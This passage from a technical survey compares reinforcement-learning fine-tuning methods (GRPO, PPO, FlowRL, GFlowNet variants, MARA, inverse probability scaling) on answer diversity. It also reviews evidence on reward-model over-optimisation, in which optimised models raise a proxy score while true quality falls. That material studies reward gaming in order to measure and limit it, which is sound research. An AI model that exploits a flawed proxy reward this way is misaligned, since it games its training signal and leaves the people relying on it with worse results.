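FlowRL has the best average at both model sizes, although it scores below GRPO on AMC 2023 at both. Most of its lead comes from the last three benchmarks. The baselines may have been weak there, since training with GRPO lowered the 32B model's Minerva score from 27.0% to 19.0%.

Average accuracy is a poor measure of collapse, because a model that repeats one correct solution 16 times scores 100%. The programming results are slightly more informative because they also show how many problems each model solved at least once in 16 attempts. On LiveCodeBench, FlowRL solved 37.4% of problems in an average attempt, compared with 35.1% for PPO and 32.8% for GRPO. With 16 attempts, the figures were 56.3%, 54.5% and 52.3%. FlowRL's lead therefore shrank a little, from 2.3 to 1.8 points over PPO and from 4.7 to 4.0 over GRPO. One would expect it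 to grow with more attempts if FlowRL's advantage came from trying more varied solutions.

For direct evidence of diversity, Zhu and colleagues asked another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to rate how much the answers to AIME problems differed from one another. FlowRL scored nearly twice as high as PPO, the best baseline. This suggests a real difference in how the answers read, but it doesn't show how many distinct correct methods each model can produce or how often it uses each one.

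### What zero loss would mean

If the loss is zero for every answer to a prompt, the expression in brackets is zero, and solving it for π gives

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp( |y| (βr̂ − log Z) )

Without the factor 1/|y|, the solution would be π_ref exp(βr̂)/Z, the usual target with a reference model. Including it multiplies the exponent by the answer's length. For answers of 1,000 tokens, β = 15 acts like β = 15,000, so any answer that scores slightly below the best has practically no chance of being sampled. The target is not proportional to the reward in either sense from the first section.

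Z is also no longer a shared constant, because each answer's probability now contains Z to the power −|y|. Suppose a reference model gives wrong answers half the time and gives each of two correct answers, one of 500 tokens and one of 1,500, a quarter of the time. Correct answers have r̂ = 1 and wrong ones r̂ = −1. The probabilities sum to 1 only if log Z is slightly below 15, which gives the short answer a target probability of 34% and the long one 66%. The long answer is almost twice as likely, even though both have the same reward and reference probability.

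The target also changes during training, because r̂ depends on the other answers in the group. In a group of eight, a correct answer has an r̂ of about 2.6 if it is the only correct one, but about 0.4 if seven are correct.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PowerFlow*, show why one can't simply drop the length factor. They trained models without any external reward, using the base model's own probabilities raised to a power above 1 as the target. Without length normalisation, the answers quickly became very short, because every extra token lowers the probability of the whole text. Their loss divides every term except log Z by |y|, including the one that defines the target. Doing the same in FlowRL's loss would mean dividing βr̂ by |y| too. The solution would then be proportional to π_ref exp(βr̂) Z^(−|y|), where length still matters but no longer multiplies β.

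### Replacing the learned Z

*GFlowRL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether FlowRL's network for log Z is useful by replacing its output with random numbers. These had a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1, to match the values the network had learned. The 7B model's average accuracy on the maths benchmarks was 36.2% with random numbers and 35.6% with the network.

These values also show how far training was from zero loss. On a prompt where half the answers are correct, zero loss needs a log Z of almost 15. With a log Z of 0.5, zero loss would require the model to raise the probability of each token in a correct answer by an average factor of e^14.5, about two million, which is impossible for most tokens.

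The gradient shows what the loss does in that situation. Each update changes an answer's log-probability in proportion to

w × ( βr̂ − log Z − (1/|y|) log [π/π_ref] ) / |y|

With βr̂ at 15 or −15 and the other two terms small, this is approximately 15r̂/|y|. Apart from the constant, GRPO makes the same update before its clipping and KL penalty. FlowRL as trained is therefore much closer to GRPO than its target suggests, and the differences in accuracy probably depend a lot on training details. Zhu and colleagues' own tests support this, since removing the weight w lowered the 7B model's average from 35.6% to 26.7%, well below GRPO's 32.5%.

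Liu and colleagues' method, GFlowRL, estimates log Z without a network. For each answer in a group, it calculates the value of log Z that would make the loss zero, then averages these values. Liu and colleagues point out the similarity to GRPO, which subtracts the group's average reward. GFlowRL also clips the influence of any single answer on the model. The 7B model scored 40.9% on the maths benchmarks with clipping and 37.0% without it, so clipping accounted for most of the lead over FlowRL, which scored 35.6%. The GFlowRL paper shares two authors with the FlowRL paper and reports the same figures for the older methods.

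GFlowRL keeps the length factor, and Liu and colleagues derive the same kind of length-dependent target from it. They consider the distortion mild because answers to a given prompt have similar lengths. Similar lengths remove the preference for long answers, but β is still multiplied by the shared length in their derivation. In their tests, accuracy varied only from 36.4% to 38.2% for β between 1 and 15, as one would expect if β mainly scales the updates and doesn't control how concentrated the trained model is.

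GFlowRL scored 3.9 for diversity on a scale from 1 to 5, as rated by a language model, compared with 2.6 for FlowRL and 1.2 for both GRPO and PPO. GFlowRL also raised average maths accuracy on two larger Qwen3 models, which activate only some of their parameters for each token. Accuracy rose from 74.5% to 78.3% on the 30-billion-parameter model and from 81.3% to 83.4% on the 235-billion-parameter model, while GRPO reached 75.8% and 82.4%. FlowRL failed to converge on either model, or in a separate task of adversarially testing other models.

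How well FlowRL compares also depends on the baseline. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?*, compared it with four reward-maximising methods on moral dilemmas, where several answers can be defensible. They expected FlowRL to do best. In every test, it scored higher than PPO and GRPO but lower than DAPO, a variant of GRPO with different rules for clipping and selecting prompts. With Qwen2.5-7B on everyday dilemmas, for example, the average scores were 0.67 for DAPO, 0.61 for FlowRL and 0.53 for GRPO. The FlowRL paper had not compared FlowRL with DAPO.

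Zhang and colleagues attribute the result to how high-scoring answers are distributed. When they mapped these answers by meaning, those to moral dilemmas lay closer together than those to maths problems. This clustering may partly come from the scorer, a small model trained to imitate GPT-5's judgements against fixed checklists. Such a scorer would tend to reward answers that cover the same points. The scores measure quality rather than variety, so the study shows that DAPO gives better answers by this standard but does not show that it avoids collapse.

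### Narrow targets under KL regularisation

GX-Chen and colleagues ask whether the usual training objective would produce varied answers even if training worked perfectly. Under KL-regularised reinforcement learning, the best policy is proportional to π_ref exp(r/λ). For two answers, the normalising constant cancels, which leaves

log [π\*(y₁)/π\*(y₂)] = log [π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)] + [r(y₁) − r(y₂)]/λ

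If λ is small, the last term magnifies any difference in reward, as in the first section's example with λ = 0.001.

When two answers have equal rewards, as with two correct answers to a maths problem, the last term is zero for any value of λ, so the optimal policy keeps the reference model's ratio between them. If the reference model writes one correct solution 15 times as often as another, so does the optimal policy, however strong the penalty is.

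If both the rewards and the reference probabilities differ, exactly one value of λ makes the two answers equally likely. In an example from GX-Chen and colleagues, the first answer has a reward of 0.75 and a reference probability of 1.7%, and the second has a reward of 1 and a reference probability of 0.26%. They are equally likely at λ = 0.132. The first is slightly more likely at λ = 0.15, and the second is slightly more likely at λ = 0.1. At λ = 0.01, the second is about ten billion times as likely as the first. When there are many good answers, a single λ will not usually make them all equally likely.

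Practical algorithms do not optimise exactly this objective. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, show that GRPO's usual KL penalty has a biased gradient. The penalty correctly estimates the size of the reverse KL divergence, but differentiating the estimate ignores the fact that the model's own probabilities determine which answers it samples. For a choice of a single token, the average gradient turns out to be that of a forward KL penalty. GX-Chen and colleagues derive the optimum for that case too:

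π\*(y) = λ π_ref(y) / [Λ − r(y)]

where Λ is a constant slightly above the highest reward, set so that the probabilities add up to 1. Take two answers with equal reference probabilities and rewards of 1 and 0.9. At λ = 0.001, the better one is now about 200 times as likely, and not 10^43 times. The target is still narrow, but far less so than the standard formula implies. With equal rewards, the answers again keep the reference model's ratio.

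### Flattening the target

GX-Chen and colleagues propose a correction called mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA). One chooses a threshold for a good answer and, among the good answers in a batch, picks the one that the reference model finds most likely. Call this answer z. Every good answer y then receives the reward

r̄(y) = r(z) + λ [log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y)]

and answers below the threshold keep their old rewards. Substituting r̄ into π_ref(y) exp(r̄(y)/λ) cancels π_ref(y), so all the good answers have the same target probability. The change in reward can be tiny. With λ = 0.001 and an answer 15 times rarer than z, a bonus of 0.0027 is enough to make them equally likely.

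In the simplest test of MARA, a 3-billion-parameter model was told to produce either 1 or 2 at random, with a reward of 1 for either number. Under ordinary KL-regularised training, every run but one ended up producing only one of the numbers. With MARA, many runs produced the two numbers about equally often, with no loss of correctness.

The gains were smaller on realistic tasks. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter chat model to answer creative questions and then counted how many clearly different answers it gave to each one:

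| Method | Different answers per question | Score from a separate reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.0 | 1.17 |
| GRPO | 4.0 | 1.32 |
| RLOO, a simple policy gradient | 3.9 | 1.28 |
| MARA with reverse KL | 4.1 | 1.45 |
| MARA with forward KL | 4.6 | 1.60 |

The standard errors are about 0.25 for the counts and 0.1 for the scores, so only the forward-KL version shows a gain in variety much larger than the noise. On a measure of diversity in meaning, MARA scored no higher than GRPO, and all the trained models scored lower than the original model. In drug design, MARA found 6,834 good molecules on one task, compared with 6,569 for REINVENT, a standard reinforcement learning method, but MARA's molecules were no more structurally diverse.

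MARA's target is uniform over the good answers instead of proportional to their rewards, which is reasonable when answers are either right or wrong. This target also removes the reference model's influence above the threshold. A nonsensical text that the scorer rates highly would have the same target probability as a fluent one, and such texts may far outnumber fluent ones. In practice, MARA only adjusts answers that the model has already produced, so early in training the reference model still provides some protection against nonsensical texts.

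The test with 1 and 2 also shows that the target doesn't fully explain collapse. The two numbers have equal rewards, so the optimal policy should keep the reference model's ratio between them. But each run produced almost entirely one number, usually 1, which the reference model preferred, but sometimes 2. Something in the training itself must have moved the models away from the target ratio.

### A feedback loop in training

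Sinha and colleagues offer an explanation: the feedback loop from the first section, which gives the likelier of two equally good answers the larger push. If training follows the exact gradient of the average reward, the logit of an answer with probability p_i and advantage a_i rises at a rate of p_i a_i. For two answers this gives

d/dt log(p_i/p_j) = p_i a_i − p_j a_j

Sinha and colleagues conclude that the ratio grows exponentially and that collapse is inevitable.

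The equation is correct, but it implies a slower collapse than that. The push depends on the advantage, and the advantage of a good answer shrinks as bad answers disappear. Suppose that A and B are correct and start with probabilities of 30% and 20%, and that the remaining 50% of answers are wrong. Solving the equation gives:

| Share of wrong answers | Ratio of A to B |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5 |
| 10% | 2.2 |
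| 1% | 4.8 |
| 0.1% | 13 |

In the long run, the ratio grows only as the square root of training time. GRPO divides the advantages by their standard deviation, which speeds up every update equally, so the ratios in the table stay the same. As noted in the first section, the probabilities don't change if every answer has the same reward, although Sinha and colleagues write that their argument doesn't depend on unequal rewards. The near-total collapse in real runs therefore probably has other causes too, such as chance in which answers a small group contains. If a group of eight contains A and wrong answers but not B, the update reinforces only A.

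Sinha and colleagues also say that the equation holds regardless of entropy bonuses, as long as the objective remains the average reward. But a fixed entropy bonus changes the objective. The new optimum is proportional to exp(r/λ), which makes A and B equally likely, and the bonus pushes the model towards it. In the example, with A at about 60% and B at about 40%, the feedback loop widens the gap at a rate of about 0.2 times the share of wrong answers, while the bonus narrows it at about 0.2 times λ. The gap therefore shrinks once the share of wrong answers falls below λ.

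With λ = 0.001, that happens only when fewer than one answer in a thousand is wrong. So a weak bonus prevents collapse in principle, but most training runs would stop long before it took effect. This fits Sinha and colleagues' observation that, in practice, diversity tends to decline despite regularisation, but not their claim that collapse is inevitable. A KL penalty works in a similar way, but it restores the reference model's ratio between answers instead of making them equally likely.

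### Dividing the reward by an answer's frequency

Their remedy, inverse probability scaling, divides each answer's reward r_i by its current probability p_i and treats that probability as a constant when computing the gradient. The factor p_i in the update cancels, and the logit now changes at a rate of

r_i − p_i Σ r_k

This is zero when p_i = r_i/Σ r_k, so the updates stop when sampling is proportional to reward. Sinha and colleagues prove that the exact dynamics always converge to this distribution if the rewards are non-negative and not all zero. For rewards of 5, 4 and 1, the probabilities are 50%, 40% and 10%. Here the score itself is used as R, with β = 1 and no exponential.

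In practice they estimate an answer's probability by its share of the group, and raise any share below a floor ε to ε. Suppose a group of 16 contains the correct answer A twelve times, another correct answer B twice, and two wrong answers, with ε = 0.2. A's reward becomes 1/0.75 = 1.3, and B's becomes 1/0.2 = 5. The group average is 1.6, so the update makes A less likely even though it is correct.

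This works only if the same answer appears more than once in a group and a program can recognise the repeats. If all 16 answers are different texts, their shares are equal, so every reward is multiplied by the same number and GRPO's normalisation removes the effect. For essays or long proofs, someone would first have to decide which texts count as the same answer.

Sinha and colleagues tested the scaled version of GRPO on grids like those in the GFlowNet papers. On a two-dimensional grid with four equally good corners, GRPO and FlowRL put most of their probability on one corner, while the scaled version found all four. Its average error per cell was 0.003, compared with 0.028 for the other two. In four dimensions, it reduced the error by only 29%.

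FlowRL's failure here isn't evidence against GFlowNets in general. Its published loss has no backward policy, so on a grid it favours cells reachable by many routes, a bias TB avoids. Its target is also exponential in the reward, so even a perfectly trained FlowRL would not have matched the proportional distribution used to measure the error.

Another experiment separates the path-count bias from the feedback loop. Two outcomes had equal rewards, but 35 routes led to one and 7 to the other. Entropy-regularised learning with λ = 1 and no correction for routes would choose the first outcome 83% of the time, in proportion to the number of routes. GRPO with an entropy bonus chose it almost every time, even though it had found both outcomes early in training. The scaled version chose the two at similar frequencies.

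The clearest results for language models come from HypoSpace, a benchmark in which each problem has a known, finite set of correct answers. Its three tasks are to propose cause-and-effect graphs that fit a set of observations, reconstruct stacks of blocks from a top-down view, and find logical formulas that fit some data. Sinha and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model with a reward of 1 for any correct answer. They gave each method the same number of samples and measured the share of all correct answers that the model found.

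| Task | GRPO | FlowRL | GRPO with inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 16.0% | 12.8% | 43.9% |
| Block structures | 31.6% | 26.9% | 90.0% |
| Logical formulas | 9.5% | 10.7% | 60.7% |

This measure counts distinct correct answers, unlike a language model's rating of diversity. FlowRL does no better than GRPO overall, as their similar updates would suggest. The scaled version finds about three to six times as many answers as GRPO.

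The method is sensitive to its settings. On the causal task, recovery ranged from 17.6% to 43.9% as Sinha and colleagues varied the group size and ε, with no steady trend. The headline figure comes from the best of the 15 combinations. The set-up also suits the method unusually well, because the answers are short and a program can tell when two are the same.

The molecule results need more caution. On a task that restricts which chemical reactions may be used, Sinha and colleagues report that their method found 1,478 good molecules within 5,000 reward evaluations, while REINVENT found one. GX-Chen and colleagues ran REINVENT on a task with the same name and quality threshold, and it found its first 100 good molecules in only about 1,400 evaluations. The set-ups may have differed, but REINVENT seems unusually weak in the newer comparison by Sinha and colleagues.

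### One reward, two objectives

A cleaner comparison changes only the objective and keeps the model and the reward fixed. Sumit Asthana, Michael Ion and Kevyn Collins-Thompson made one in September 2026 in *Beyond Mode Collapse* (a different paper from the one on KL divergences in the first section, which has the same main title). They generate artificial tutoring conversations in two stages. A small recurrent network plans a sequence of moves, such as hints, questions and corrections, and a large language model then turns the plan into dialogue. The reward measures how closely the plan resembles real conversations.

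They trained the planner once with TB and once with REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method. The table shows the results when GPT-5.6 Terra wrote the dialogue, along with the scores of real conversations held out from training.

| | TB | REINFORCE | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of the real range (1 is best) | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.96 |
| Resemblance to real conversations (1 is best) | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
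| Outliers | 11.7% | 0.6% | 5.0% |

REINFORCE concentrated on one common type of conversation. TB covered over three times as much of the real range of conversations, but it also produced many more outliers, meaning conversations unusually far from any in the training data. A sampler that works as intended should occasionally produce low-reward plans, and together these can make up a noticeable share of its output.

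The variety was useful for training classifiers to predict whether a real student's confusion had been resolved. Classifiers trained on the artificial conversations from TB had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) of 0.65, while those trained on the REINFORCE conversations scored 0.29. Always guessing the more common outcome would score 0.37, and classifiers trained on real conversations scored 0.79.

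The advantage was less clear on emotional-support conversations. With Gemini 2.5 Flash writing the dialogue, TB's coverage was 0.50 and REINFORCE's was 0.12. But simply asking Gemini to write whole conversations gave coverage of 0.42, with 1.3% outliers compared with 24.9% for TB.

Wang and colleagues, who developed RapTB, saw a similar contrast when they fine-tuned a language model itself. PPO collapsed to a single mode on both tasks under the same reward as the GFlowNet losses. These comparisons show that a proportional target can preserve variety that reward maximisation loses, but they don't show that pursuing such a target requires a GFlowNet. Asthana and colleagues describe a REINFORCE baseline without an entropy bonus. Because each of their plans has only one building order, REINFORCE with log R as the reward and an entropy bonus of weight 1 would have had the same target as TB and,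 on its own samples, the same average update.

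## Does sampling reduce exploitation of proxy rewards in practice?

A varied, high-scoring batch can still consist entirely of objects whose proxy scores are too high. To find out whether a sampler exploits a proxy less than a maximiser does, researchers need a second, more accurate score. Few GFlowNet experiments have one, and most of those that do also use other safeguards, such as a reference model or a search limited to familiar objects.

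### Over-optimisation curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the standard measurement in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They replaced human judgement with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, whose score they called the gold reward. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the labels, and then optimised language models against each proxy. As a language model moved away from its starting point, its gold score rose and then fell, while its proxy score kept rising.

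Gao and colleagues tested PPO and best-of-n, which draws n answers from the initial model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model, the gold scores closely followed these formulas:

- Best-of-n: d(a − b d)
- PPO: d(a − b log d)

The constants a and b differ between methods and proxies. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b). If a is 1 and b is 1/4, the peak is at d = 2, a KL divergence of 4, which best-of-n reaches with about 150 answers. With about 24 million answers, the gain falls back to zero. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) adds that the turning point must depend on the number of comparisons used to train the proxy.

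KL divergence is a poor scale for comparing methods, because PPO moves much further from the initial model than best-of-n does for the same gain. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score, the two methods looked much more alike. A fair test of sampling would therefore compare true scores at equal proxy scores.

Neither method samples proportionally, but PPO with a KL penalty targets a distribution proportional to π_ref exp(r/λ). When Gao and colleagues varied the penalty, the gold score depended only on how far the model had moved from π_ref, so the penalty had the same effect on it as stopping early. At a given distance, the penalty raised the proxy score without measurably raising the gold score. They caution that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

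A simple model of training shows why a penalty and early stopping might be equivalent. Suppose each update multiplies every answer's probability by exp(ηr), where η is a small step size, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. This is an idealised form of reward maximisation called natural policy gradient. After k updates from π_ref, the policy is proportional to π_ref exp(kηr), which is the KL-regularised optimum for λ = 1/(kη). A maximiser that stops early therefore has the same distribution, and so the same true reward, as a perfectly trained sampler with the same average proxy score. A sampler with this target can do better than an early-stopped maximiser only because real training departs from this ideal.

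Methods with proportional targets over-optimise in practice. DPO, which trains a language model directly on people's preferences, has the same ideal optimum as KL-regularised reinforcement learning. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the PPO formula also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. Khalaf and colleagues tested best-of-Poisson, which draws a random number of answers and comes close to the KL-regularised optimum. When the proxy was wrong about the highest-scoring answers, the true reward eventually fell for both best-of-Poisson and best-of-n. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows theoretically that the effect of a wrong proxy grows exponentially as the KL penalty weakens.

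*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) compares the two approaches in a model small enough to solve exactly. The initial policy has a true reward of 0.31, and the proxy overrates some rare, poor outputs. As the pressure to score well increases, the true reward of the entropy-regularised optimum rises to 0.67 and then falls to 0.40. Selecting the best-scoring output from ever larger batches raises the true reward to 0.68 and then lowers it towards 0.10. The regularised optimum would also approach 0.10 if the pressure kept growing, because it would concentrate on the same output. The two peaks are almost equal, so sampling has no advantage here when both methods are well tuned. With a second proxy, whose largest error is on an already common output, both methods reduce the true reward from the start.

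No published study seems to plot these curves for a GFlowNet and a maximiser at equal proxy scores. The nearest evidence comes from design problems in which researchers can check the proxy against a better score.

### The active-learning loop

In drug and protein design, researchers often alternate between using a proxy and correcting it. This is called active learning, and each round has four steps:

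1. Fit a proxy to all the objects whose true scores are known.
2. Train the sampler with the proxy as its reward.
3. Sample a batch and score it with the oracle, the more expensive test that the proxy imitates.
4. Add the new scores to the data, and refit the proxy.

The loop itself reduces exploitation, for a maximiser as well as a sampler. If either proposes objects that the proxy overrates, the oracle gives them low scores and the next proxy learns to score them low too.

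Bengio and colleagues ran two such experiments in 2021. In one, on a four-dimensional grid, the oracle was the true reward and the proxy was a Gaussian process, a statistical model that interpolates between known points. The initial data contained 512 points. The GFlowNet improved the true reward of its ten best points faster than MCMC or PPO did. After the last round, the average distance between the ten best points was 0.83 for the GFlowNet, 0.61 for MCMC and 0.51 for PPO.

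In the other experiment, the proxy was a neural network trained on 2,000 molecules scored by AutoDock, a docking program. Each method proposed 200 new molecules per round, which AutoDock then scored. The GFlowNet found better molecules than random selection or MARS, the MCMC method for molecules. The average similarity between molecules was 0.60 in the initial data, and among the best molecules after the final round it was 0.54 for the GFlowNet and 0.64 for MARS. PPO's training diverged every time, so the results include no reward-maximising method.

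Because docking is itself a proxy, this experiment can show whether a sampler avoids the neural network's errors, but not whether it avoids AutoDock's.

### Peptides, DNA and a fluorescent protein

*Biological Sequence Design with GFlowNets* (Jain, Bengio and colleagues, 2022) compared a GFlowNet with several other methods on three tasks. Its version, GFlowNet-AL, adds training partly on sequences from the existing data and adjusts the reward for the proxy's uncertainty, estimated from the disagreement among several networks.

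The main reward was an upper confidence bound, the predicted score plus a multiple of its standard deviation. If the multiple is 1, a sequence with a predicted score of 5 and a standard deviation of 2 gets a reward of 7. The cautious adjustment discussed earlier would lower the same score to 3. Favouring uncertain sequences makes sense when further rounds will follow, because each mistake uses up one test and its result improves the proxy. If there is only one round, it can draw the sampler towards the proxy's errors.

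The table shows the average true score of the best sequences, with their diversity (the average distance between them) in brackets. DynaPPO uses PPO in the same kind of loop. COMs (conservative objective models) starts from known sequences and changes them to score higher on a deliberately pessimistic proxy.

| Method | Antimicrobial peptides | DNA | Fluorescent protein |
|---|---|---|---|
| GFlowNet-AL | 0.932 (22.3) | 0.84 (4.5) | 0.05 (21.6) |
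| GFlowNet without the additions | 0.868 (11.3) | 0.72 (4.7) | Not given |
| DynaPPO | 0.938 (12.1) | 0.58 (5.2) | 0.05 (12.5) |
| COMs | 0.761 (19.4) | 0.74 (4.4) | 0.83 (8.6) |

On the peptide task, which had ten rounds of 1,000 sequences, GFlowNet-AL and DynaPPO scored about equally well, but GFlowNet-AL's sequences were much more diverse. Sampling alone did not produce this diversity, since the plain GFlowNet's sequences were slightly less diverse than DynaPPO's and also scored lower. A version that used the existing data but no uncertainty estimates reached a score of 0.909 and a diversity of 16.4, and the uncertainty estimates accounted for the rest of the gain.

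The DNA task gives the best evidence for sampling. It had a single round of 128 sequences, each eight letters long, and the true scores came from laboratory measurements. The plain GFlowNet scored 0.72 and DynaPPO 0.58. Each sequence has only one building order, so the path-count bias can't explain the gap. Diversity can't explain it either, because DynaPPO's batch was more diverse. But the table gives only true scores, so DynaPPO may have been worse at finding sequences that the proxy rated highly.

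The protein task tests exploitation most directly. The data were mutations of a single protein, and Jain and colleagues note that a proxy trained on a biased part of such data can have peaks that the true reward lacks. GFlowNet-AL and DynaPPO both scored 0.05, while COMs scored 0.83. GFlowNet-AL had the most diverse batch of the eight methods tested, but diversity doesn't help if almost none of the candidates work. These figures replace the original results for this task, in which Jain and colleagues found several problems.

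Caution has a drawback too, since COMs had the lowest score on peptides. Jain and colleagues attribute this to its local search around known sequences, which does badly when the aim is a large, varied batch.

### Staying close to known sequences

*Improved Off-policy Reinforcement Learning in Biological Sequence Design* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2024) adds this kind of caution to a GFlowNet. Its method, δ-conservative search, picks a high-scoring sequence from the data and masks each letter with probability δ. The GFlowNet fills in the masked letters and trains on the completed sequence. With δ = 1, it generates the whole sequence from scratch, as usual, while with δ = 0.05 it replaces about 12 letters of a 238-letter protein. The method can also reduce δ for sequences on which the proxy is uncertain.

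To show why limiting the search to nearby sequences might help, Kim and colleagues made a harder version of the DNA task, with an initial dataset of 1,024 sequences close to one another. The proxy predicted the scores of these sequences well but was much less reliable further away. Limiting the search kept it where the proxy was more accurate, and the true scores improved.

The effect was large on two difficult versions of the fluorescent protein task. The table shows the median score of the best 128 sequences after 15 rounds. AdaLead is a hill-climbing method that repeatedly mutates good sequences and does not sample in proportion to reward.

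| Method | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| GFlowNet-AL | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| GFlowNet-AL with δ = 0.05 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| GFlowNet-AL with δ = 0.01 | 1.06 | 0.86 |
| AdaLead | 0.93 | 0.75 |

The GFlowNet did well only when it changed about two letters at a time. AdaLead also stays near known sequences, and it did far better than the unrestricted GFlowNet. Most of the improvement therefore comes from searching near known sequences. The best GFlowNet version still did slightly better than AdaLead, which might be due to sampling or to other differences between the methods.

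Kim and colleagues also tried the search with three other entropy-regularised losses, which have the same target as trajectory balance (TB) on these tasks. The next table shows the average score of the best 128 sequences after ten rounds on an easier version of the protein task.

| Method | Without conservative search | With conservative search |
|---|---|---|
| GFlowNet-AL (TB) | 3.508 | 3.569 |
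| Soft Q-learning | 3.331 | 3.573 |
| VarGrad | 3.331 | 3.567 |
| Soft path consistency learning | 3.331 | 3.578 |
| DyNA PPO | 3.331 | Not given |

The best 128 sequences in the initial data have an average score of 3.331, so methods with this score made no progress in ten rounds. Three of the four methods with a proportional target did no better than PPO until Kim and colleagues added the conservative search. One of them, VarGrad, is TB with Z estimated from each batch instead of learned. GFlowNet-AL's lead in the first column may therefore come more from its implementation than from its target.

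DyNA PPO (which Jain and colleagues call DynaPPO) may also be a weak maximiser. In a ten-round version of the DNA task, it averaged 0.761, compared with 0.947 for GFlowNet-AL and 0.939 for AdaLead. The large gap between DyNA PPO and the plain GFlowNet in Jain and colleagues' DNA experiment therefore provides little evidence about maximisers in general.

Conservative search builds the batch that goes to the oracle by partly rewriting good known sequences, so the batch doesn't follow the proportional distribution R(x)/Z over the whole space. Diversity fell from 60 to 46 on the easier protein task, but on a virus protein used in gene therapy it rose from 4 to 11, and the average score rose from 0.513 to 0.665.

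### Scheduling with an inaccurate cost model

*Robust Scheduling with GFlowNets* comes closest to a comparison at equal proxy reward. The task is to divide a computer program's operations among four processors so that the program finishes quickly. The proxy estimates the running time as if every operation's duration were known exactly and data moved between processors instantly. The study then tested the schedules in three more realistic simulations. One had errors in the durations, and the other two had slow data transfers due to limited bandwidth or long delays.

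The GFlowNet and PPO each generated 1,000 schedules for a program with about 78 operations and kept the 100 with the highest proxy scores. A genetic algorithm supplied 100 schedules from its final population, and a standard heuristic supplied one. The table gives the speedup over a single processor. For the three simulations, this is the speedup of the fastest schedule after all the candidates were tested.

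| Method | Proxy | Wrong durations | Limited bandwidth | Long delays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GFlowNet | 3.21 | 3.05 | 1.78 | 2.11 |
| PPO | 3.28 | 3.07 | 1.38 | 1.87 |
| Genetic algorithm | 3.22 | 2.86 | 1.29 | 1.80 |
| Standard heuristic | 3.23 | 2.75 | 1.02 | 1.74 |

The proxy scores were nearly equal, but the GFlowNet did best in the two simulations with slow data transfers. Its schedules were more varied than PPO's. Schedules with the same proxy score can differ greatly in how much data they move, so a varied set is more likely to include one that moves little. The GFlowNet had no advantage over PPO when only the durations had errors.

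This supports the hedging argument, which applies when someone can test a batch and keep the best candidate. The table gives the best result among up to 100 candidates, so it doesn't show that a typical GFlowNet schedule exploits the proxy less. The comparison with PPO is also noisy. With limited bandwidth, PPO's standard deviation across runs was 0.49, larger than the gap between PPO and the GFlowNet, and some PPO runs did well.

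The methods also used different reward scales. The GFlowNet drew its schedules from a target distribution proportional to exp(speedup/0.005), which makes a schedule with a speedup of 3.2 about 500 million times as likely as one with 3.1. PPO divided the speedup by 0.25, and its entropy bonus shrank during training. PPO with a larger, constant bonus might have kept more variety, but the study didn't test this.

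The study also trained the methods on eight real programs and tested them on four others. The GFlowNet again did best in all three simulations, but PPO failed to converge and had a much lower proxy score. PPO's schedules were mostly more varied than the genetic algorithm's but performed worse, so variety was not enough without good proxy scores.

### Fine-tuned image models

Over-optimisation is easy to see in image models, whose pictures can become nearly identical or stop looking natural. In *Efficient Diversity-Preserving Diffusion Alignment via Gradient-Informed GFlowNets*, Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion to raise the Aesthetic Score of its images, which is predicted by a network trained on human ratings. They warn that even a model that samples in proportion to this reward alone may over-optimise it and stop producing natural-looking images, so they multiply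 the reward by the image's probability under the original model. Their method, ∇-GFlowNet, also uses the reward's gradient, which shows how to change an image to raise its score.

The table shows results after up to 200 updates. Drift is how far the images have moved from those of the original model, measured by FID, a standard statistical distance.

| Method | Target | Aesthetic Score | Diversity | Drift |
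|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | None | 5.83 | 35.9 | 216 |
| DDPO | Highest reward | 6.68 | 33.0 | 312 |
| DRaFT-LV | Highest reward, using gradients | 10.21 | 6.4 | 1,854 |
| DAG-DB | Proportional to R^β | 7.73 | 15.9 | 595 |
| Residual DB | R^β times reference model | 7.20 | 19.4 | 1,065 |
| ∇-GFlowNet | The same, using gradients | 7.90 | 29.7 | 317 |

DRaFT-LV has clearly over-optimized the reward. *Value Gradient Guidance for Flow Matching Alignment* (2025) notes that Aesthetic Scores near 9 typically mean that a model has completely forgotten its original training. But the methods in the table stopped at very different scores, so the table can't show which of them exploits the reward least. Liu and colleagues also compared checkpoints throughout training and reported that ∇-GFlowNet had a better trade-off between reward, diversity and drift than the other methods. This is closer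 to a comparison at equal proxy reward, although low drift doesn't necessarily mean high quality.

The benefit of the reference model is hard to isolate. Adding it to the target without gradients raised average drift from 595 to 1,065, but the standard deviation was 587, so the difference could be chance. Drift fell sharply only in the version that also used gradients. ∇-GFlowNet and DRaFT-LV reached similar rewards (0.353 and 0.375) when trained on another learned reward, the Human Preference Score. Their diversity (24.4 and 21.1) and drift (1,000 and 1,164) were also much closer in that case.

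These models also probably do not sample in proportion to any reward. Liu and colleagues treated the Aesthetic Score as log R and tested values of β from 5,000 to 10,000. At β = 5,000, a score difference of 0.01 multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring image by e^50, or about 5 × 10^21. A perfectly trained model would therefore produce almost only the highest-scoring images that the reference model can generate. The images are probably still varied after 200 updates because training stopped well before that point.

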